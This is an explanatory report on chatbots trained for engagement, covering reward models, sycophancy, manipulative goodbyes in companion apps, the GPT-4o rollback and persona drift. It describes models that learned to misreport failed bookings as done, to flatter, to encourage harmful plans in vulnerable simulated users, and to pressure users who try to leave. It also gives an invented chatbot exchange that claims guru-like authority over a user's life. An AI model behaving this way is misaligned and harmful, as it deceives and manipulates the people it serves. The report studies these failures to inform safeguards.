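# Chatbots Built for Engagement: User Dependence, Guru-Like Personas, and What Consent and Disclosure Safeguards Can Do

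## Engagement, dependence and guru-like personas: the background

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People use them for code, homework and letters, but also for company, comfort and advice on how to live. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this second kind of use. They offer "companions", characters with a name and a personality that a user can talk to for months. People also use general-purpose assistants this way, though that is not their main purpose.

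This use raises concern because a company that earns money when people return has a reason to train its chatbot to do whatever brings them back, and because some users are glad to let the chatbot lead. When both are true, a chatbot that began by answering questions can end up telling someone what their life means and what to do with it. The way developers make these models helps explain how this happens.

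### How a chat model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 30 countries helped guide, divides the development of AI models into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model. For text, the model repeatedly predicts the next word while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, or "weights", to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet an assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

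Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how the developer lays out the conversation as a script with one part for the user and one for an "Assistant", and the model supplies the Assistant's lines. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good lines written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes replies like the high-rated ones more likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI wants its signals to reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

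No one can rate every reply by hand, so developers usually train a second program, a reward model, to predict the ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People compare two replies, A and B. The reward model gives each a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible:

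P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance. The chat model is then trained to produce replies that score highly, so whatever influenced people's choices, good or bad, can shape its replies.

Those people may be trained annotators or ordinary users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators following guidelines may not share the public's priorities, and that developers should learn from users directly. They considered signals such as thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether the user returns the next day. They settled on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users attach to about one message in a thousand, and trained a model on a million examples to predict it. They chose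 it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week.

An *engagement objective* is a training or product target that rewards continued use, such as conversation length, return visits or approval ratings. Ratings count because a developer may choose them partly for their link with return visits. Nie and colleagues say they aim to raise the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the measured periods in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. One signal they tried was whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. A person may do that because the reply helped or because it left them more worried, and the signal is the same in both cases. Useful tools get return visits too, so an engagement objective is not in itself evidence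 of harm.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, points out that most preference data record what people like in the short term, and that training on human feedback can favour agreement over accuracy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became noticeably sycophantic.

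### Why one model can speak as many characters

A program that predicts text has to predict many kinds of writers. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same is true of a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's characters. Post-training selects and refines that character. They are unsure how complete this picture is, but it explains why a model can answer as a pirate or a physician without new training.

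A *persona* is the character a model speaks as, whether the developer set it, the user requested it, or it emerged during the conversation. Researchers use the word loosely, and in response *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes limiting it to the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes, so that someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has a single persona. The wider sense is more useful here because the troubling cases often involve a character that neither the developer nor the user asked for. *Persona drift* is a model's gradual move away from its trained default character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that post-training steers a model towards the Assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there.

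A *guru-like persona* claims special insight into the user or reality, and the user treats it as an authority on how to live. A wise hermit who narrates a bedtime story at the user's request doesn't qualify, because the user doesn't treat the hermit as an authority. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a discussion of a "sacred" text that a language model composed, warns that if a user wants to believe they are talking to a god-like being, the model may well convince them that they are. Sharma and colleagues found that some users addressed Claude as "Master", "owner" or "guru".

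### Dependence and its neighbours

*Dependence* is a pattern in which a user keeps seeking the chatbot, or cannot easily do without it, whether or not it helps. The threshold is hard to define. In research on decision-making, over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, note that emotional support has no equivalent test, and that a cut-off by amount would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. They look instead for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, similarly examines what the use has displaced. One user in that study used the system almost daily while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

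In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define *emotional dependence* as involving "intense emotional need and craving", "an unhealthy pattern of submission", and patterns such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. This is narrower than dependence in general, since a person can be unable to plan a day without a chatbot and feel no craving. The mention of submission also ties dependence to the question of who is in charge.

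These terms have no settled definitions. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from the study of addiction. Participants used "dependence" to mean a mixture of constant use, saving effort and handing tasks to the chatbot. Figures for "AI dependence" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured it.

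Four other things resemble dependence and may occur without it:

- Ordinary reliance: a bookkeeper drafts every payment reminder with a chatbot, and writes them herself when it is down.
- Chosen deference: a runner decides to follow a chatbot's training plan for twelve weeks without arguing, and drops it when his knee hurts.
- Attachment: a widower looks forward to his evening chat with a companion character and still sees his friends on Sundays.
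- Delusion: a man believes that a chatbot has chosen him to save mankind, and no evidence can move him.

Deference is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues give the examples of children deferring to their parents and patients to their doctors. They see a problem when deference leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with the person's own values. People can also become attached to a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is. Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), compare chatbot companions to characters in a novel, except that the user helps to write them. They cite Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She did not believe that he was real, but she said his effects on her life were. Moore, Mehta and colleagues, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), use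 a psychiatric manual that defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. They write of "AI delusions" rather than the popular "AI psychosis" because a delusion is a symptom and not a diagnosis.

### From a schedule to a permission

The following conversation is invented. Martin works in billing at a dental supplier and has five exchanges with a chatbot over a few weeks.

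1. Martin asks for a weekly schedule that fits in his job, two evenings at the gym and a bookkeeping course. The chatbot draws one up.
2. He reports that he skipped both gym evenings and asks what might help. The chatbot offers three ideas, asks which suits him, and adds that he has remarkable self-discipline.
3. Martin replies that he is tired of choosing and would rather hear each morning what to do. The chatbot agrees and gives him his instructions for Tuesday.
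4. He writes that work has left him drained again and asks what that means. The chatbot answers that it sees him more clearly than the people around him do, and that his true self is refusing a life too small for it.
5. Martin asks whether he may hand in his notice on Friday. The chatbot replies that he is ready and has its permission.

The first two exchanges are ordinary reliance, except for the compliment, which is sycophantic because Martin has just skipped the gym twice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates requests for information or strategy, which leave the judgement to the user, from requests for the judgement itself. It classes asking for "a good place to start" as strategy because the user isn't seeking a single definitive answer. Martin's second request is also for strategy.

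The frame shifts at the third exchange, from brainstorming to instruction. A *frame shift* is a change in what a conversation counts as, for example from fiction to fact. *Passive use*, in which the chatbot leads and the user accepts, asks for the next instruction, or leaves judgments to it, also begins here. The request is not foolish, and it would be a clear case of chosen deference if Martin had said that he wanted to try this for a fortnight. But nobody has said how far the new arrangement goes, and at the fourth exchange the frame shifts again, from Martin's week to who Martin is. The chatbot now speaks as a guru-like persona. This is *overreach*, which means claiming more knowledge, authority or closeness than the chatbot has grounds for or the user agreed to. A few messages about gym evenings don't give it grounds to judge Martin's true self, and he had agreed only to a morning timetable.

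By the fifth exchange, Martin is asking the chatbot for permission. *Authority projection* means treating the chatbot as a superior whose permission or commands count. Sharma and colleagues grade it from mild ("you're the expert on this") through moderate ("you know better than me") to severe ("I submit to your wisdom completely"), and their examples include people asking "can I" and "may I" about basic decisions. If Martin had asked what to check before resigning, the topic would have been just as serious, but he would still have been using the chatbot as a planning aid. Five exchanges are not enough to tell whether he is dependent. That would take evidence that he keeps asking when the answers do him no good, or that he cannot easily manage without them.

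"Frame shift" and "guru-like persona" are descriptive labels for what happens in a conversation like this one. They are not diagnoses of Martin or settled technical terms with an agreed test.

Several safeguards could apply here. A detector would need to pick up the change at the third exchange, or the fourth at the latest. A *consent-aware guardrail* lets a chatbot take on a role or authority only with the user's informed, current and revocable agreement. Under this guardrail, the chatbot would ask Martin what he wants instructions about and for how long. *Uncertainty disclosure* tells the user how well founded a claim is and what information the chatbot lacks, which at the fifth exchange would include Martin's savings and his chances of finding other work. *Identity disclosure* tells the user that they are talking to a machine, which Martin already knows.

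### Kinds of evidence

Real conversations are harder to interpret than Martin's, and each way of studying them has limits. Training experiments and live product tests, such as the week-long trials in which Nie and colleagues gave a new model to randomly chosen users, can show that a change in training alters replies or raises use, but higher use does not prove that people are better off. Studies of model internals can trace a change of persona inside the model and test its causes by directly altering the model's activity. Lu and colleagues did this with three openly available models, partly in conversations with simulated users, so applying their findings to real people using commercial products remains an inference. Controlled trials assign people at random to different chatbots or conditions and give the best evidence that one of them caused a change in loneliness or reliance, though an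 average can hide a severe reaction in a few participants, and a short trial can miss slow effects. Logs of ordinary use record what people do when no researcher has set them a task. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025, but because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next, they mainly rate the potential for harm. Case reports give the closest view of harm. Moore and colleagues examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. Such a sample can show, message by message, how a conversation went wrong, but not how common such conversations are or whether the person would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

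## What happens when chatbots are rewarded for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) frankly describes how Chai's researchers and several outside collaborators made such a chatbot hold people's attention. They assume that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Their chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that is tiny by present standards. But they describe every step between what a user does and what the chatbot writes next, and the same steps would work with a far better model.

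### Chai's reward for getting an answer

Their main measure is mean conversation length. Treat a conversation C as a series of pairs, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply, and write |C| for the number of pairs. For a set D of conversations, the measure is:

MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|

|D| is the number of conversations, and the sum runs over all of them. Three conversations of 4, 6 and 20 pairs have a mean length of 10.

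To raise this number, the researchers had to find out which replies kept people talking. Paid raters are slow and expensive, and they struggle to judge how engaging a reply is. Irvine and colleagues therefore took their labels from what users did next. A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with T replies, T − i user messages follow reply number i, so the label for that reply is:

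y_i = 1 if T − i ≥ K, and y_i = 0 otherwise

With K = 1, any answer from the user makes the reply a success.

Suppose a woman wants help with a difficult message to her landlord, and the chatbot gives ten replies. The first nine ask questions and offer drafts that aren't quite right. The tenth gives her the wording she needs, so she copies it and closes the app. With K = 1, the first nine replies get the label 1, and the tenth, the only one that solved her problem, gets 0. With K = 2, the ninth reply also gets 0.

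Some wrong labels do little damage. People sometimes stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as a bus arriving, and this happens after good and bad replies alike, so the errors roughly cancel out over millions of conversations. But a reply that resolves the user's question tends to end the conversation because it is good, so the labels consistently count against such replies.

Irvine and colleagues next trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would earn the label 1, given the conversation so far:

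R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 | r_i, u_1 … u_i, r_1 … r_(i−1))

Here u stands for the user's messages and r for the chatbot's replies. They left the chatbot's own weights alone. At each turn it wrote N candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score:

r_i = the r in {r_i^1, …, r_i^N} for which R(r) is greatest

Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, and Chai usually used N = 4. Suppose the woman had written back that the message was sent and she felt better, and the four candidate replies had scored 0.58, 0.71, 0.77 and 0.90. If "Well done, sleep well" had scored 0.58 and "What will you do if he refuses?" had scored 0.90, she would have seen the question, even though nobody had told the chatbot to worry her.

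### Longer conversations and more return visits

Chai tested the method with A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behavior. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether users wrote back made conversations about 51% longer than with no reward model. The largest gain was 70%. Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, so length depends partly on factors other than what the chatbot writes.

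They measured return visits by day-30 retention, the share of new users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. For this test they compared three kinds of label. The first recorded whether the user wrote back. The second counted a reply as good if the user didn't press the app's "retry" button, which asks for a different reply. The third counted a reply as good only if the user wrote back and didn't press "retry". The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

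| What the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are also relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% improvement raises that to 13%.

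The label that increased conversation length the most also improved retention the least. People came back more when the chatbot avoided replies they disliked than when it just kept them talking, so longer conversations and more return visits can require different behaviour. Chai did not measure whether users were less lonely, better informed or sleeping properly.

Explicit ratings were a weak signal on this app. About 84% of users' ratings were four stars, the highest possible, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Training a chatbot to win users' approval is more dangerous when some users approve of replies that harm them.

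### Training on the approval of vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained on users' ratings. They simulated the users with language models because testing on real people would have been costly and hard to justify. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to the simulated users, who in effect gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle with the new version.

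They built four settings and ran the training separately in each:

- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and likes to hear encouragement. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Booking assistance.** The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
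- **Action advice.** The user can't decide whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** The user's question gives away an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The starting model did almost none of this, apart from some bad advice in the third setting and a fair amount of political agreement. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew worse. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

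Users probably don't all reward bad advice, so the therapy experiment used two groups, a "gameable" group and one that gave sensible feedback. Each user had a short written background, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot therapist and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. The result held when the backgrounds no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

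This behavior is hard to catch in product testing. In a trial with 10,000 people, 200 would get a harmful chatbot and 9,800 a sensible one, and the approval of the 200 would raise the average score. Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as it had before training. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost never led it to drop the harmful advice and nearly always justified the advice as being for the user's own good.

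Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly, but benchmark scores improved, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

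How far these results apply to real people is debatable. Simulated users approve of whatever their prompts make them approve of. In the action-advice setting, the researchers made users who took the harmful step enjoy it and rate the chatbot accordingly, a setup they call unrealistic. The written backgrounds also made vulnerable people easier to identify than they would be in a first conversation, though a chatbot that remembers past chats might have similar clues. Commercial developers also combine user approval with other reward signals, which may limit its effect. Williams and colleagues respond that their result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful replies, which seems a modest assumption. The experiments show that training on approval can produce a chatbot that treats users who seem dependent worse than others, but they can't show how often this happens in real products.

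### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to hundreds of millions of people. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

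OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before release. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off, though several were more bothered by its tone and style than by flattery. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

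The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company later promised to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

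OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Of the many versions of the update that engineers had made, one known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's manner objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

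The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was better at math, science and coding than earlier ones. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included GG.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no test of the same update without that signal. It also called its explanation an early assessment. Employees told the *Times* that the company's own inquiry found it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That finding fits the simulation results of Williams and colleagues, but it didn't come from a controlled experiment. The episode is better evidence about the limits of testing for approval and daily return, because the model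 won on both and OpenAI still withdrew it within days as unfit for use. The A/B tests may even have been right about what most people liked, since the complaints came from the most vocal users. In that case, the mistake was to maximise what people liked that week.

### When the user says goodbye

It is usually impossible to tell from a transcript whether a user wants the conversation to continue, but a goodbye makes it clear that they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and users were more likely to say one the longer the conversation had gone on.

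They then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds. In these replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed it would suffer if left alone, tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie, pressed the user to answer a question, carried on as if nobody had said goodbye, or described holding the user back by force.

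PolyBuzz did this in 59% of farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, never did. De Freitas and colleagues' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish.

The audit shows that the tactics are common and appear after only a few minutes of conversation, but not what causes them. A character might cling to the user because the company rewarded return visits in training, because its creator wrote it as a jealous lover, or because jealous lovers are common in the fiction that language models learn from. Chai, the only one of the five companies whose engagement reward is described above, had the lowest rate of these tactics, though its 2025 app may have worked quite differently from the 2023 system.

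To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their analysis plan in advance. After exclusions, 1,161 participants each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4-based companion. The researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned message, either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

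After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. All five manipulative lines raised both figures. The hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", raised them most, to 3.60 messages and 98 seconds. The averages for the other four lines ranged from 0.93 messages for the plea "I exist solely for you, remember?" to 1.59 for a character who grabbed the user by the arm.

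The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read Jessie's answer. The hook worked mainly by making them curious. All five lines also made people angry, and the angrier participants sent more messages and more words without staying longer, which suggests short bursts of protest. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra use. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative farewell, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Some were polite, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening, while others asked Jessie whether the message was a threat.

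A follow-up study with 1,160 people compared the hook with the polite farewell after a chat of either 5 or 15 minutes. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship with the chatbot. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but didn't change enjoyment, which stayed at about 57.

The effects were small in absolute terms. Paid participants chatted for an extra minute or so, which is far from dependence. They hadn't chosen their companion, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might feel much guiltier, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. Still, the experiment used random assignment and showed that a chatbot can keep people chatting after they say they want to stop, without increasing their enjoyment.

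### Does engagement measure value?

One reply is that people come back to things that help them. OpenAI made this argument three months after the rollback, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company wrote that it cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. But it also tracks return visits as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to".

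Return visits can be a sign that a chatbot is useful. A student who passes an exam with a chatbot's help will probably use it for the next one. A chatbot that is dull, wrong or rude loses its users, and a company that ignored return visits would miss that. Chai's figures support this argument too, since the retry label brought people back by making the chatbot avoid replies they had rejected. Some manipulation may also hurt retention. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a goodbye exchange on a made-up app and asked what they would do. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the character grabbed the user.

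The hook, however, made people no more likely than the neutral farewell did to want to quit the app or criticise it to others, even though it had kept people longest in the earlier experiment. People rated it as more manipulative, but apparently they didn't mind enough to act. A company that tested only for use and complaints would therefore find no problem with it.

Return visits are weak evidence of value because users may come back out of dependence rather than satisfaction. Asking users what they think doesn't fully solve this, since Sharma and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Early reactions can also mislead. In a controlled trial, chatbots' appeal declined over four weeks.

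OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also suggests that people can prefer a model for reasons other than better answers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. According to the story, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted on ziyunli's personal page, prerelease versions heavily trained on these signals showed little improvement on the company's tests of science and reasoning. Such tests don't measure warmth or a pleasant style, which also have value, but the result means that a rise in use can't be treated as a measure of a rise in accuracy.

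Engagement is some evidence that users find a chatbot valuable, and return visits are better evidence than long conversations. Engagement is least reliable as evidence for people who find it hard to stop or who like being told what to do. Average engagement can rise by the same amount whether most users benefit greatly or a few are seriously harmed. To tell which has happened, a company would have to measure something else, such as whether users finished their task, left when they said they wanted to, or were still glad of the conversation a month later.

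### What companies said in 2026 about their targets

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Its statement of principles, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), includes the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The promise does not cover return visits, which OpenAI had said five months earlier that it monitored. A company can keep this promise and still train its chatbot to increase daily use, because the number of daily users can rise while each of them spends less time.

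Other reports suggest that daily use mattered a great deal to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff he was declaring a "Code Orange" over competition and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted by Mint. Those signals include one-click feedback from users, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman reportedly thought that the company had dealt with the worst effects of using this data and could now use it to gain many more daily users.

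The commercial pressure continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the company was still struggling to keep subscribers. OpenAI also began to charge some advertisers by the click. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes this as tying revenue to user engagement, which is true of engagement with the ads. Revenue is less closely tied to long or frequent conversations, though every extra visit is another chance to show an ad. In a March 2026 update on its ad tests, included in *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (the Filipino edition of the page), OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people dismissed the ads, but these results don't show whether users are becoming dependent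 on ChatGPT.

Anthropic took the opposite position on advertising in February 2026, promising in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads. One reason it gave was that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to maximise time spent and return visits. Anthropic argues that these measures may not match real helpfulness, since the most useful conversation may be a short one. The argument is sound, and it also suits a company that earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts and competes with OpenAI. Subscriptions still give a company a reason to keep people coming back, because people who stop using a chatbot tend to stop paying for it. But they weaken the reason to prolong each conversation, since a longer chat uses more computing time and brings in no extra fee.

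Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a list of reward signals and their weights with its promise, so outsiders can't check either promise against the training. Meta has been more direct, with Nie and colleagues naming higher engagement as the goal for its AI characters.

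## How models drift away from the assistant role

Rewards during training shape the character a chatbot starts with, but that character can change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found a way to measure this change inside the model. Their method requires access to a model's internals, so they used three models with publicly downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

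### From 275 roles to one axis

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether they could tell from these activations which character the model is playing.

The researchers drew up 275 roles, from reviewer and tutor to oracle, ghost and hive. For each role, they used five instructions telling the model to play it and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 replies per role. A second language model checked whether each reply was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. They averaged the model's activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies to get a role vector, a list of numbers that represents the role.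 They calculated the same average for the model's ordinary behaviour, using either no instruction or a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

Each role vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find out how the roles differ, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining spread, and so on. It took between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. The default assistant lay almost at one extreme of this direction, but far from the extremes of the other directions. So the biggest difference between roles seemed to be how much they resembled the assistant.

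The researchers then defined this difference directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

The second mean covers only replies in which the model fully took on the role and never mentioned being an AI. The resulting axis points in much the same direction as the first principal component. Lu and colleagues recommend subtracting the means for other models, because a model's first component may not separate the assistant from other roles.

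A made-up example with two dimensions shows how the measurement works. Suppose the default assistant's mean activation is (4, 5), and there are only three roles: a reviewer at (3, 4), a ghost at (0, 0) and a bard at (0, −1). The mean of the roles is (1, 1), so the axis is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8). The position of any activation h on the axis is its projection:

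h · v = 0.6 × (first number) + 0.8 × (second number)

| Character | Activation | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Reviewer | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Ghost | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Bard | (0, −1) | −0.8 |

If a reply later in the conversation has an average activation of (2, 1), its position is 2.0, so the model has moved a long way from its default. But a reply at (−2, 4) also has a position of 2.0, because the projection measures only how far a character is from the assistant along one line.

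### What lies at each end

The roles nearest the assistant end of the first component included consultant, evaluator, reviewer and analyst. The roles at the other end were bard, trickster and prophet in Gemma, wanderer and exile in Qwen, and ghost, hermit and leviathan in Llama. Lu and colleagues also compared the Assistant Axis with 240 character traits. In Qwen, "transparent" and "grounded" were associated with the assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" with the other.

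To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to their activations as they generated text. They gave each model a professional role, such as economist or debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen answered that it was a language model. With moderate steering away from the assistant, it claimed as the economist to have been born in São Paulo, and as the debugger to be Alex Carter, a developer with ten years' experience. With stronger steering, the debugger's output included a prayer to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also produced mystical, poetic prose under strong steering, while Qwen more often made up a human biography.

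Part of this contrast seems to come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models wrote more about being therapists and consultants and less about religious or spiritual purposes. Training on human writing may therefore teach a model to distinguish helpful professionals from mystics before anyone trains it as an assistant.

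This suggests that a guru-like persona could emerge without anyone choosing it. If a conversation moves the model far enough from the assistant role, the model may begin to speak mystically. Mystical personas do appear in the chat logs of people who came to harm, but this doesn't show that the personas arose in this way. Strong steering is an artificial intervention, and a conversation may never move a model as far. A user can also ask for a guru outright, or a model trained on approval can learn that flattering talk about someone's destiny earns high ratings.

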